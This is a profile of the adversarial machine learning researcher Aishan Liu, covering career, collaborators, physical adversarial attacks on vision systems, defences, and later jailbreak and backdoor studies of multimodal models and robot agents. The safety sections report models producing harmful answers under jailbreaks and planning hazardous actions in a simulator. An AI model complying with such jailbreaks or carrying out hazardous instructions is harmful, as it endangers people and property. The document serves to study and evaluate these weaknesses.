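# Aishan Liu: career and research in adversarial machine learning

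## Education, posts and regular co-authors

Aishan Liu (刘艾杉) is a computer scientist and associate professor at Beihang University, a technical university in Beijing. Liu studies how attackers can make machine-learning systems fail, and how developers can find these weaknesses beforehand and guard against them. The work up to 2023 is mostly about computer vision, for example patterns that fool an automatic shop check-out. Since 2024 more of it has been about language models, models that read both images and text, and robots controlled by such models. Liu's personal homepage describes the aim as learning systems that are "both intelligent and trustworthy". It lists research interests including attacks and defences, fairness testing, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model).

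A few terms recur in this research. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when an attacker or ordinary noise alters its inputs. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so it learns to resist them. An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted pattern that makes a vision model misread the scene it appears in. An attacker can stick a patch on a real object, so they don't need access to the computer that processes the picture.

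A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, such as text and images. An embodied agent is an AI system, such as a robot, that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space. A jailbreak of an embodied agent can result in an action rather than text, and Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) stress in *AGENTSAFE* that such actions may be irreversible. Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. They compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules.

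### Degrees, internship and visits

Aishan Liu earned a bachelor's degree in 2013, a master's in 2016 and a doctorate in 2021, all from Beihang. Wei Li supervised the first two degrees and jointly supervised the doctorate with Xianglong Liu. During the doctorate, Aishan Liu interned at Tencent's AI Lab under Liwei Wang in 2019, with support from Tencent's Rhino-Bird Elite Program, then visited Dacheng Tao at the University of Sydney in 2020 and Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021. Liu then became an associate professor in Beihang's computer science department.

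Liu's author page on dblp, a public computer science bibliography, has the fullest list of Liu's publications and contains no joint paper with Liwei Wang. Tao had already co-authored a paper with Liu in 2019, on generating adversarial patches, so the Sydney visit extended an existing collaboration. Tao is also the last author of a paper on attacking embodied agents from 2020, the year of the visit.

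Liu's connection with Song likewise predates the stay at Berkeley. Song co-authored a December 2020 preprint on defending a model against several types of perturbation at once, but is not listed on the 2024 journal version. Song and Liu later co-authored a 2021 robustness benchmark, a 2021 workshop and a 2025 report on a safety challenge. The dblp list includes no joint journal article or full conference paper. Berkeley therefore seems to have mattered more for large collective projects than for a continuing line of research.

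The earliest publication listed under Liu's name, from 2015, is about automated debugging of programs with several bugs rather than adversarial machine learning. It dates from Liu's master's years, and the topic fits the laboratory where Liu has mostly worked.

### The laboratory

Liu's homepage lists Liu's workplace as the State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment, a research unit with national status at Beihang University. According to the university's *State Key Laboratory of software development environment* (2014), the State Development Planning Commission decided in 1988 to set up the laboratory. Construction began in 1992, and the laboratory passed the national acceptance check in 1995. In 2014 it had 61 doctoral students and 25 permanent staff, including 8 professors and 12 associate professors.

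Beihang University's *State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment* (2017) lists the laboratory's research directions as software theory, the management of very large collections of unstructured data, the Internet of Things, and environments for developing and running software. Artificial intelligence was not originally one of its fields. The director at that time, Ma Dianfu, worked on service-oriented software and on safety-critical embedded software, meaning programs inside machines whose failure can injure people. This background may help explain why Liu's work emphasizes testing and why some of it appears at software-engineering conferences, though Liu does not make this connection on the homepage.

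The laboratory's name appears to have changed. *Uncovering Strategic Egoism Behaviors in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists Aishan Liu's affiliation as "SKLCCSE, Beihang University". Hu, a doctoral student whom Xianglong Liu co-supervises, spells the name out as the State Key Laboratory of Complex & Critical Software Environment. Beihang University's *School of Software* uses "National Key Laboratory" for the same unit, and a Beihang staff page gives the Chinese name as 复杂关键软件环境全国重点实验室. The English variants are thus translations of one name.

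These affiliations suggest that the new laboratory is the old one renamed, though Beihang has not announced this on those pages. The inference is fairly safe, since the same people have moved from one name to the other with no sign of a change of employer. The homepages of Aishan Liu and Xianglong Liu still use the older name, probably because nobody has updated them.

### The main collaborators

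On 5 February 2026, the dblp list for Aishan Liu had 75 journal and conference papers, excluding preprints and one edited volume. Three of them are probably by other people with the same name, which has to be settled before counting joint papers.

One of the three doubtful papers, from the 2020 SIGdial conference, is about dialogue systems that learn board games. The other two, from the 2021 CSDM Asia conference on complex systems, are about analysing written requirements and modelling air traffic control. None of their co-authors appears elsewhere in the list, and none of the three papers is in Liu's *Selected Publications*. Absence from a selection is weak evidence on its own, and Liu did publish on dialogue about video scenes in 2022, but that paper is in the selection and has Xianglong Liu as a co-author. Excluding the three papers brings the total to 72. It does not affect the figures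 for the collaborators below, none of whom worked on those papers.

**Xianglong Liu** is an author of 51 of the 72. A full professor at Beihang and Aishan Liu's second doctoral supervisor, Xianglong Liu took a bachelor's degree and a doctorate under Wei Li, the first supervisor. dblp lists no joint paper by Wei Li and Aishan Liu. Since Aishan Liu's doctorate, the two Lius have written and taught together as colleagues. In November 2025 Xianglong Liu was also affiliated with Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing and with the Institute of Dataspace.

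Besides work on attacks, the joint papers include several on compressing models so that they run on less hardware. Among these, *BiBERT* (2022) reduces a language model to binary values, and *LLMCBench* (2024) is a benchmark for the compression of large language models. *RobustMQ* (2023) connects the two topics by measuring how robust models are after quantization, a form of compression that stores a model's numbers at lower precision. This matters in practice because companies often install the compressed version of a model.

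**Dacheng Tao**, Liu's host in Sydney, has written 24 papers with Liu. By June 2025, Liu and colleagues listed Tao's affiliation as Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Tao's name comes last on 22 of the 24 papers. In computer science that position usually goes to the senior researcher, who may have advised on the work or led the group that produced it. The order of names does not show how much Tao did of either on a given paper. The collaboration has continued for years after the visit and covers nearly every subject Liu has worked on, from patches to language models.

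**Jiakai Wang**, who has written 19 papers with Liu, specialises in physical-world attacks. These are difficult because a printed pattern has to work from different angles, at different distances and in different light, whereas an attacker can set every pixel of an image file exactly. Wang completed a doctorate at Beihang in 2022 under the same two supervisors as Liu and is now an associate researcher at Zhongguancun Laboratory. The two worked together on the check-out patches of 2020, adversarial camouflage in 2021 and *X-Adv* (2023), which uses physical objects to attack the X-ray detection of prohibited items. Wang regards such attacks as a way to make AI more secure. The group at Zhongguancun Laboratory follows the same reasoning. According to Hu, it builds physical adversarial examples to evaluate and improve the vision models used in applications such as self-driving cars.

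**Siyuan Liang**, also at Nanyang Technological University by June 2025, has written 25 papers with Liu. Liang is an author of all ten papers in the dblp count with "backdoor" or "Trojan" (another word for a backdoor) in the title. They include *BadCLIP* (2024), an attack on models that learn to match pictures with text, and *ICLShield* (2025), on backdoors that work through the examples a user puts in a prompt. *BDefects4NN* (2025) takes a software-testing approach, providing a database of backdoored networks for testing tools that locate the fault. Liang and Liu's first published paper together, from 2022, is about stealing an object detector's knowledge by querying it. They have also worked together on X-ray screening, lane detection and social bias.

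**Zonghao Ying** is the most recent of the regular collaborators, and the one whose work with Liu is most understated by a count of published papers. Ying is an author of only 3 of the 72 published papers, but including preprints there are 14 distinct joint works, all since June 2024. Ying is first author of 8. The joint works are about jailbreaks and safety tests. They cover how to bypass a multimodal model's refusals with an image and a text prompt together, how well GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models withstand attacks, and how to measure the safety of multimodal models (*SafeBench*) and of robots (*AGENTSAFE*, where Ying and Liu contributed equally). The 2025 papers list Ying's affiliation as Beihang.

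Tianlin Li co-authored 11 of the 72 papers, including much of the research on fairness (whether a model treats groups of people alike) and most of the papers in software-engineering venues.

Liu's role has shifted over time, as is normal when a doctoral student goes on to head a group. Liu is first author of 13 of the 72 papers, the most recent from 2025, and *Selected Publications* lists Liu as corresponding author of 17 papers, all from 2021 or later. A corresponding author answers for the paper and has often supervised it. Readers who attribute "Liu's attacks" or "Liu's benchmarks" to Liu alone will therefore usually be wrong about who ran the experiments.

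Liu's output has grown from 2 journal and conference papers in 2019 to about 15 a year from 2023 to 2025, according to dblp. The site also lists 37 preprints for 2025, some of them early versions of papers that later appeared elsewhere.

### Where the work appears

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review the full paper before accepting it. The table shows how many papers Liu has published in the leading conferences and journals of four fields, based on the dblp list of 5 February 2026.

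| Field | Venues counted | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | CVPR and ECCV conferences; *International Journal of Computer Vision* | 15 | *BadCLIP*, CVPR 2024 |
| Machine learning | ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS conferences | 7 | *ICLShield*, ICML 2025 |
| Security | USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and ACM CCS conferences; *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* | 7 | *X-Adv*, USENIX Security 2023 |
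| Software engineering | ICSE and ISSTA conferences; *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* | 5 | *BDefects4NN*, ICSE 2025 |

The most frequent venue is ACM Multimedia, a conference on systems that handle images, video and sound, which doesn't fit neatly into any of these fields. It accounts for 13 entries, including a workshop overview. Other entries are in general AI conferences such as AAAI and IJCAI, and in image processing journals.

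Most of Liu's papers are on computer vision, as one would expect from someone who started with adversarial patches. The security papers are fewer, but they matter for interpreting the rest. To publish an attack at USENIX Security, researchers must convince reviewers who study intrusions for a living and tend to ask what the attacker would need to know and whether the attack would work outside the laboratory.

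### Teaching, service and an award

Zonghao Ying's *Service* page lists two of Liu's courses on which Ying was a teaching assistant: Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, for postgraduates, in autumn 2024, and Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Security, for undergraduates, in spring 2025. Liu taught the undergraduate course with Yunhong Wang and Xianglong Liu, who also co-wrote Aishan Liu's 2025 textbook on AI security. On the homepage, Aishan Liu invites applications from doctoral, master's and visiting students.

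Liu has also been an area chair at several conferences, overseeing the reviewers for a batch of submissions and recommending which to accept. On a page about professional service, Liu lists this role at IJCAI in 2021 and, in 2024, at NeurIPS, the separate NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, the IEEE Conference on Artificial Intelligence and the International Conference on Pattern Recognition. ICML 2025 invited Liu to be an area chair in December 2024. Liu has also guest-edited special issues of the journals *Pattern Recognition*, *Visual Intelligence* and *Electronics*.

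The workshops are a more distinctive contribution, because their organisers choose the theme. In 2021 Liu helped to found a workshop on adversarial learning at ACM Multimedia, with co-organisers including Song, Tao, Alan Yuille and Anima Anandkumar. From 2022 to 2025 Liu co-organised an annual workshop on adversarial machine learning at CVPR, the main North American vision conference. The 2022 and 2023 titles included the phrase "the art of robustness". The 2024 theme was the robustness of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build other systems on. The 2025 workshop also had foundation models in its title and added a competition with prizes. Liu's own research made a similar shift towards foundation models in those years.

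*GenderCARE*, a framework for measuring and reducing gender bias in large language models, received the Distinguished Artifact Award at ACM CCS 2024, a major security conference. Such awards recognise a paper's code and data, and whether other people can use them, rather than its argument. Kunsheng Tang is the first of the paper's ten authors and Liu is the fourth. None of Liu's five main collaborators took part. This is Liu's best-documented prize, although most of Liu's published work is on attacks rather than bias.

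## Attacks on vision systems in the physical world, and defences, 2019–2023

Between 2019 and 2023, Aishan Liu and co-authors attacked models that recognise groceries, agents that explore simulated houses, and detectors that search X-ray scans of baggage. They also designed training methods to make models harder to fool. Vision models then were mostly specialised classifiers and detectors, so the figures below may not apply to current models.

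### The perturbation problem

Most of this work starts from one mathematical problem. A model f receives an image x whose correct label is y. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the loss as large as possible without exceeding a budget ε:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, which researchers usually measure with one of three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm allows a faint change everywhere, while a limit on the ℓ1 norm also allows a large change to a few pixels.

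A linear model shows why faint changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. To lower the score, an attacker reduces every pixel with a positive weight by 0.005 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00005, but together they lower it by 0.5. A score of 0.3 would fall to −0.2, flipping the decision if the model's threshold is zero. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by about 0.005, a hundred times less, because most of the shifts would cancel out.

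*Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) derives the best attack on a linear classifier for each norm. The largest possible shift in the classifier's output is therefore the budget ε multiplied by the size of the weights, measured in a matching norm. For an ℓ∞ budget, that norm is ℓ1. The weights in the example have an ℓ1 size of 100, so the largest shift is again 0.005 × 100 = 0.5. With an ℓ1 budget of 50, the total change in the example, the attacker could get the same shift by moving just 50 pixels from one end of a 0-to-1 scale to the other.

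Deep networks are not linear, so attackers have no such formula. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates how the loss responds to each pixel, takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, brings the change back within the budget if necessary, and repeats. Researchers call this a white-box attack because it requires access to the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and often develops the change on a different model in the hope that it will transfer to the target.

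A patch attack has a different constraint. The attacker may change pixels by any amount, but only within a small area. If M is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ δ

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. To make a printed patch work under changing conditions, researchers optimise its average effect over many simulated views, with different angles, distances and light, instead of its effect on a single image.

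### Three attacks

In *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* (2020), Liu, Wang and colleagues aimed to make a single patch that would work on almost any product. Automatic checkouts identify a customer's shopping from camera images, and stickers on groceries attract little attention. Because vision models rely heavily on texture, the researchers started the optimisation from textures in images that were already difficult for the model. They also generated images called prototypes, which represent the model's characteristic picture of each class, and used them in place of many real product photographs. Using 1,000 prototypes was about as effective as using 2,000 photographs.

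The attack targeted a ResNet-152 classifier for a dataset of 200 grocery categories. A patch covering 0.38% of the image cut the classifier's accuracy to 5.42%, whereas patches from three earlier methods left it between 19.78% and 38.89%. The same patch transferred unevenly to other models, reducing ResNet-101's accuracy to 22.24% but leaving VGG-16's at 73.72%, almost the same as with an older patch.

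For the physical trial, Liu and colleagues used image recognition on Taobao and JD, two large Chinese shopping platforms, as a stand-in for a checkout. The researchers had not trained either system. They photographed four products from five angles and at four distances, with and without a printed patch. With the patch, accuracy fell from 100% to 56.25% on Taobao and from 95% to 55% on JD. The sample was small, and the trial did not include a plain sticker for comparison, so covering part of the product may account for some of the drop.

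**Embodied agents.** *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack tested entirely in simulation, on agents that moved through virtual houses and answered questions such as which room a chessboard was in. Because these agents draw on a series of views, the attack first estimated which recent views had most influenced the answer, then altered the textures of objects visible in them. For the chessboard question, it altered the textures of a sofa and a laptop, since the agent used the surrounding furniture to recognise the room.

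The main agent's accuracy fell from 50.23% to 6.17% when it started 10 steps from its target, and from 39.94% to 3.42% when it started 50 steps away. In a separate task of recognising partly hidden objects, accuracy fell from 89.91% to 18.32%. Earlier attacks designed for static scenes left the question-answering agent with 13% to 17% accuracy, so using the sequence of views made a clear difference. The attack was weaker when Liu and colleagues displayed the altered houses with the simulator's original graphics software instead of the version they had used to develop the changes. They left the bigger step of moving to real rooms and cameras to future work.

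**Baggage screening.** X-ray images mainly record material, thickness and shape, so a printed pattern has almost no effect on them. In *X-Adv* (2023), Liu, Guo and colleagues tested whether a detector would miss or mislabel a prohibited item if the bag also contained specially shaped objects that did not cover the item. They scanned real bags with a commercial machine of a type common at stations and airports.

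The researchers scored detectors out of 100 by mean average precision, which combines how many items a detector finds with how many of its alarms are correct. One detector scored 91.35 on ordinary bags and 33.16 when the objects were in the positions the attack had selected. It scored 50.97 after small shifts and rotations, and 76.17 when the objects were placed at random. A second detector showed the same pattern. The attack therefore depends heavily on position, which is hard to control in a bag that people carry and put on a conveyor belt.

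Liu and colleagues used a commercial scanner but trained their own detectors, because the manufacturer's detection software was a trade secret. In their ethics statement, they nevertheless describe even commercial systems as easily deceived, which goes beyond what they tested. They reported the results and countermeasures to two X-ray security providers and an airport user. They also pointed out that human inspectors would still make it difficult to get a prohibited item through.

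### Two defences

Adversarial training, the usual defence, searches for the change to each image that raises the model's loss most, then adjusts the model's weights to lower that loss. This tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images and may not protect against other kinds of attack. Liu's two defences each address one of these problems.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, put the noise inside the network. A deep network processes an image in a series of layers, and a small disturbance can grow as it passes through them. Training proceeds as follows:

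1. The network classifies a batch of unaltered images, and the training program works backwards from the loss to find out how to adjust the weights. The same calculation shows which changes to each hidden layer's values would raise the loss.
2. For each layer, the program stores a small amount of noise in that harmful direction.
3. The same images go through the network again, this time with the stored noise added at each layer, and the weights adjust to reduce the loss despite the noise.
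4. The program updates the noise and repeats the process a few times before moving to the next batch. The finished model runs without the noise, so it is no slower than an ordinary one.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. A VGG-16 network trained this way classified 91.7% of unaltered images correctly, close to the 92.1% of an undefended network and well above the 83.1% of one trained on PGD attacks. It was also more robust to ordinary corruptions such as blur. Under a white-box PGD attack, it scored 28.9%, against 41.4% for PGD training. This result does not support Liu and colleagues' claim that their method outperformed its rivals in the white-box tests apart from a slight weakness on ImageNet, a larger image collection. Combining the two methods raised accuracy under attack to 44.3% but lowered accuracy on unaltered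 images to 82.0%, removing the new method's main advantage.

Noise in the first four layers worked best, and adding it to deeper layers made the model less robust. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, noise in an early layer can change the output more because it passes through more of the network. This partly explains why the early layers worked best, but not why noise in the deeper layers did harm.

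Gated batch normalization, proposed in the 2020 paper that also contains the linear derivation, addresses the second problem. A CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ attacks withstood 42.1% of them but only 17.9% of ℓ1 attacks. Liu and co-authors suggested that different kinds of perturbation are like data from different sources, with different statistics. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale values using a running mean and variance. If all inputs share one running mean and variance, the statistics of the different kinds of perturbation get mixed together.

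The method keeps four sets of statistics, one for unaltered images and one for each of the three norms. During training, the program creates three attacked versions of every batch and sends each through its own normalization branch, while the rest of the network's weights are shared. A small additional network, the gate, learns to recognise the kind of input. Nobody labels the inputs once the model is in use, so the gate estimates a probability for each kind, and the layer averages the four branches, weighted by those probabilities.

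On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 network using the method correctly classified 48.7% of test images under every attack tried, compared with 37.9% for the best earlier method. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 80.7%, nine points below that of an undefended network. Liu and colleagues also attacked the gate directly and found about the same robustness. When they left one of the three norms out of training, protection against attacks using that norm weakened but was still better than with no defence.

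### How architecture affects robustness

A comparison of defences can mislead if the underlying networks already differ in robustness. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) therefore compared 49 existing network designs and about 1,200 produced by automated search, all on ImageNet. It tested them against adversarial noise, natural noise such as blur, and "system noise", which comes from small differences in how software decodes or resizes an image. Liu was one of four equal first authors.

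The main comparison was between convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring regions, and transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. At similar sizes and with matched training, convolutional networks were more robust to natural and system noise, while transformers were more robust to adversarial noise. None of the training techniques helped every design against every kind of noise. Rankings could also change with an attack's perturbation budget, so a robustness score from a single attack is a poor basis for choosing a model. Under a PGD attack, the transformer DeiT was more robust than the convolutional ResNeXt at a budget of 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255.

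Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) followed this up in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, published at CVPR 2023. They trained 20 designs against ℓ∞ attacks only and tested them against all three norms. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that six of the designs classified correctly. The last column counts an image only if the model got it right under every attack, including a stronger ℓ∞ attack not shown here.

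| Design | Type | Unaltered | ℓ∞ (trained) | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | Transformer | 75.99 | 46.48 | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 |
| ViT | Transformer | 78.76 | 46.02 | 30.86 | 39.27 | 29.24 |
| VGG | Convolutional | 84.30 | 50.87 | 26.78 | 31.48 | 25.32 |
| Swin | Transformer | 80.44 | 48.61 | 26.58 | 30.47 | 25.04 |
| ResNet | Convolutional | 87.92 | 54.18 | 17.52 | 15.90 | 14.32 |
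| CvT | Transformer with convolutions | 73.76 | 41.36 | 12.75 | 9.25 | 8.76 |

ResNet did better than PVTv2 on the attack used in training but far worse on the others. Liu and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks tend to overfit to the training attack. There were exceptions, as VGG slightly outperformed Swin and CvT came last of all 20 architectures. PVTv2 was also about 12 points less accurate than ResNet on unaltered images, a major drawback for a system that is rarely attacked.

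Their theoretical explanation concerns sparsity, meaning that many of a network's weights are close to zero. For a linear classifier, adversarial training adds a term to a standard bound on how badly a model may do on new data. If the ℓ2 size of the weights is limited, that term includes a factor equal to the square root of the number of input values, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. If the ℓ1 size is limited, which favours sparse weights, the factor is 1. PVTv2 and another robust design, CoAtNet, had the sparsest weights. This fits the theory, but the bound applies to much simpler models, and the comparison does not establish that sparsity caused the robustness.

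### Do real attackers need such perturbations?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had already argued that most papers on defences studied abstract games with no connection to a specific security concern. Many of these papers assumed that an attacker must start from a given image and change it only slightly. By contrast, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want to see the match and don't mind obvious changes. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and to give at least one realistic example. They did not object to studying perturbations for other reasons, such as understanding how models generalise.

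The physical trials meet part of this demand. The checkout study has a plausible setting, because a sticker on a carton only has to look unsuspicious and the attacker can choose both the product and the sticker. However, a dishonest customer may well find it easier to leave an item in a bag. *X-Adv* has the most convincing attacker of the three, a smuggler who has an obvious motive, must keep the prohibited item in the bag, and does not need the scan to look almost unchanged. The remaining doubts are practical and concern positioning, the untested commercial software and the human inspector. The embodied-agent study meets the demand least well, since it doesn't explain why someone able to alter the furniture throughout a house would need to keep the changes faint.

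The objection has more force against the defences. The tests of both defences, like the 2023 architecture study, mainly measure robustness to small changes spread over an image. Stickers and extra objects in a bag are different kinds of change. Liu and colleagues found that training a baggage detector on ordinary PGD attacks gave it little protection against *X-Adv*, while training on *X-Adv* objects worked much better. A detector of the same type scored 19.20 under attack without a defence and 53.47 with this training, and its performance on ordinary scans did not suffer. Robustness to small perturbations is therefore weak evidence of security against physical attacks. The objection applies less to the results on blur and other everyday corruptions, which occur without an attacker.

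### Developments since 2023

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) considers architecture, pre-training and optimisation strategy as factors in robust training. It cites the 2023 architecture study, as well as work on larger-scale adversarial training and on vision-language models.

Liu's own work on physical attacks moved to lane-detection systems in 2024. That year Liu co-authored a study of physical backdoor attacks on these systems and *LanEvil*, a benchmark of how well they cope with misleading features of the road environment. In 2025 Liu co-authored a paper on X-ray screening that offers a benchmark and a method for detecting prohibited items.

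## Safety tests and defences for multimodal models and robots, 2024–2026

Since 2024, Aishan Liu and co-authors have put more effort into measuring how often models produce harmful answers and actions, and into preventing them. They made this change because a model that writes text can give someone dangerous instructions, and a robot that follows a model's plan can break things or injure people. The grocery classifiers and baggage detectors that Liu's group attacked before 2024 could fail only by giving a wrong answer.

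Images give an attacker a second route into a multimodal model, and teaching a language model to read them may weaken its safety training. In *SafeBench*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared six groups of multimodal models with the language models inside them. All but one of the multimodal models gave harmful answers more often than the language model alone.

Attacks on robots can also have physical consequences. In Liu's 2020 attack on embodied agents, the worst outcome was a wrong answer about a virtual house. Newer agents turn an instruction into a series of movements that a real robot can carry out.

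The group has also published jailbreak and backdoor attacks on language models, multimodal models, driving systems and robots. According to dblp, a report on the ATLAS Challenge 2025, a safety competition, has 47 authors, including Liu, Dawn Song, Alan Yuille, Philip Torr and Dacheng Tao.

### Attack success rate and the judge

For harmful text, attack success rate is a simple fraction:

attack success rate = (unsafe responses ÷ all responses) × 100%

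Deciding which responses are unsafe is difficult, and different criteria can give different unsafe rates for the same responses. Suppose a model receives 20 harmful requests. It refuses 10, gives usable harmful instructions for 4, answers 3 in a vague and harmless way, and produces gibberish for the other 3. If the judge counts only usable instructions as unsafe, the rate is 4/20, or 20%. If the judge counts everything except a refusal as unsafe, the rate is 10/20, or 50%. If the researchers discard the gibberish, the first rate becomes 4/17, or 24%.

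People can judge a few hundred responses, but having them read tens of thousands is expensive, so researchers usually use another language model as the judge. The results then depend partly on which model they choose and what instructions they give it.

### Harmful answers

*SafeBench* tests multimodal models with 2,300 pairs of a harmful request and a matching image. To choose the risks, Ying and Liu's team asked ten language models which scenarios were most dangerous and sorted the answers into eight broad categories, such as violence, and 23 narrower ones. The language models wrote 1,000 requests for each narrow category, GPT-4o scored them for feasibility, harmfulness and suitability, and the team kept the best 100 in each. For the images, one model described a scene, a second drew it, and a third checked the picture against the description and suggested changes.

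A "jury" of five small open models judges the responses. Each juror has a different role, such as a wise elder, and first gives its own verdict with reasons. The jurors then read each other's opinions and may change their votes, and the majority decides. On a subset of 500 requests, the jury agreed closely with five human volunteers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The individual jurors' agreement with the final verdict rose from 0.37 to 0.61 after discussion. This rise is weaker evidence than the agreement with the volunteers, because jurors who simply gave in to the majority would also produce it.

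The six commercial models gave unsafe responses to 2.0% of requests on average, compared with 28.3% for the 15 open models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.7%, and Qwen2-VL-2B the highest, 55.1%. Ying and colleagues describe ShareGPT4V as the least safe model, but its rate was 38.8%. Open models are not necessarily unsafe, since the small open model Phi-3-Vision had a rate of 1.2%, lower than GPT-4o's 3.4%.

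With the same text, images that matched the request drew more harmful answers than blank, noisy or unrelated ones. Existing jailbreak methods had a larger effect, raising Qwen-VL-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 10.4% to between 50% and 68%. The size of that rise is approximate, because the starting figure is the same as the model's average on the full benchmark, while the attacked figures come from the smaller subset. Even so, a model that refuses plain requests may do badly against someone trying to get round its refusals.

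The second study, *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), examined four models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It tested two of them, the language models V3 and R1, on 3,100 cases in Chinese and English. It used the five risk categories and 31 subcategories from a Chinese standard for generative AI services: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of rights, and unreliable service in high-security uses. The study did not score the last category because judging it requires specialist knowledge. A political answer that is unsafe under this standard might be acceptable elsewhere, so the study's rates are not comparable with those from *SafeBench*.

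GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B judged the text responses. People also checked all of V3's and R1's responses to a version of the test with jailbreaks added, and samples of the other responses. Averaged over the four scored categories, V3's attack success rate was 9.3% in Chinese and 12.9% in English. R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored 22.5% and 62.2%. Ying and colleagues report an average gap of 21.7 points between the languages, but nearly all of it comes from R1. They also state that rates were higher in English in every category, although V3's rate for commercial misconduct was slightly higher in Chinese.

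They attribute R1's higher rates to its visible reasoning. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, also did badly in Chinese, at 26.6%, while the conventional Qwen-Max scored 3.6%. The jailbreak results fit this explanation less well, because R1 generally did better than V3. R1's rates were roughly 80% to 95% in most categories, while many of V3's were between 95% and 100%. The models also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of visible reasoning.

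DeepSeek-VL2, which reads images and text, often responded with repeated characters or meaningless words, which the judge classed as safe. Its low rates of unsafe responses on some tests therefore partly reflect an inability to answer. Janus-Pro-7B, which generates images, produced unsafe pictures for 43.7% of 671 prompts, compared with 39.9% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The difference was larger for sexual content, at 74% compared with 47%.

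Ying and colleagues call their study the first comprehensive safety evaluation of the DeepSeek models. A month earlier, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) had tested R1 and V3 in Chinese, also using categories from the government standard. The later study mainly adds a wider range of models.

### Harmful actions

*AGENTSAFE* tests an embodied agent as it recognises objects, makes a plan and carries it out. Liu and colleagues used 45 rooms in AI2-THOR, a household simulator, and wrote 450 ordinary instructions and 1,350 hazardous ones. Inspired by Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, they divided the hazardous instructions equally between harm to people, to the surroundings and to the robot itself. They then applied six jailbreak methods to each hazardous instruction, which added 8,100 variants.

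Two papers report different sizes for the benchmark because they count different things. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives 8,100 hazardous instructions, which is the number of jailbroken variants. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) gives 9,900, which also includes the originals and the ordinary instructions.

Liu and colleagues tested five models as the agent's "brain". GPT-4 judged whether each model had refused or produced a complete plan, and the simulator showed whether the plan worked. The table gives percentages, with averages over the three kinds of harm in the last two columns.

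| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Refused: harm to people | Refused: harm to surroundings | Refused: harm to robot | Refused: average | Refused: average with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | 4.7 | 90.0 | 27.6 | 33.3 | 50.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 84.7 | 11.6 | 21.8 | 39.3 | 60.5 |
| Grok-2 Vision | 67.3 | 60.2 | 4.2 | 7.8 | 24.1 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.8 | 46.4 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 18.4 | 37.8 |
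| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.1 | 32.2 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 13.0 | 28.3 |

Every model complied much more often with instructions to damage the surroundings than with instructions to hurt a person. Liu and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks significantly reduced refusals, but their figures show this only for GLM. The other four models refused more often when the instructions were jailbroken, and they produced fewer complete plans. GPT-4o's rate of complete plans for harming the surroundings fell from 75.1% to 21.2%. The jailbreaks may have made some requests look more suspicious and others too confusing to plan. When GLM received jailbroken instructions to harm itself, about three-quarters of its responses were neither a refusal nor a valid plan.

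Few harmful plans succeeded in the simulator. GPT-4o carried out 11.3% of the original instructions to harm people, the highest rate of the five models, though Liu and colleagues name Grok as the highest, with 4.4%. GLM carried out none, but this was at least partly because it lacked skill, as it also completed fewer than 5% of ordinary tasks. A more capable model with the same refusal rate could do more harm.

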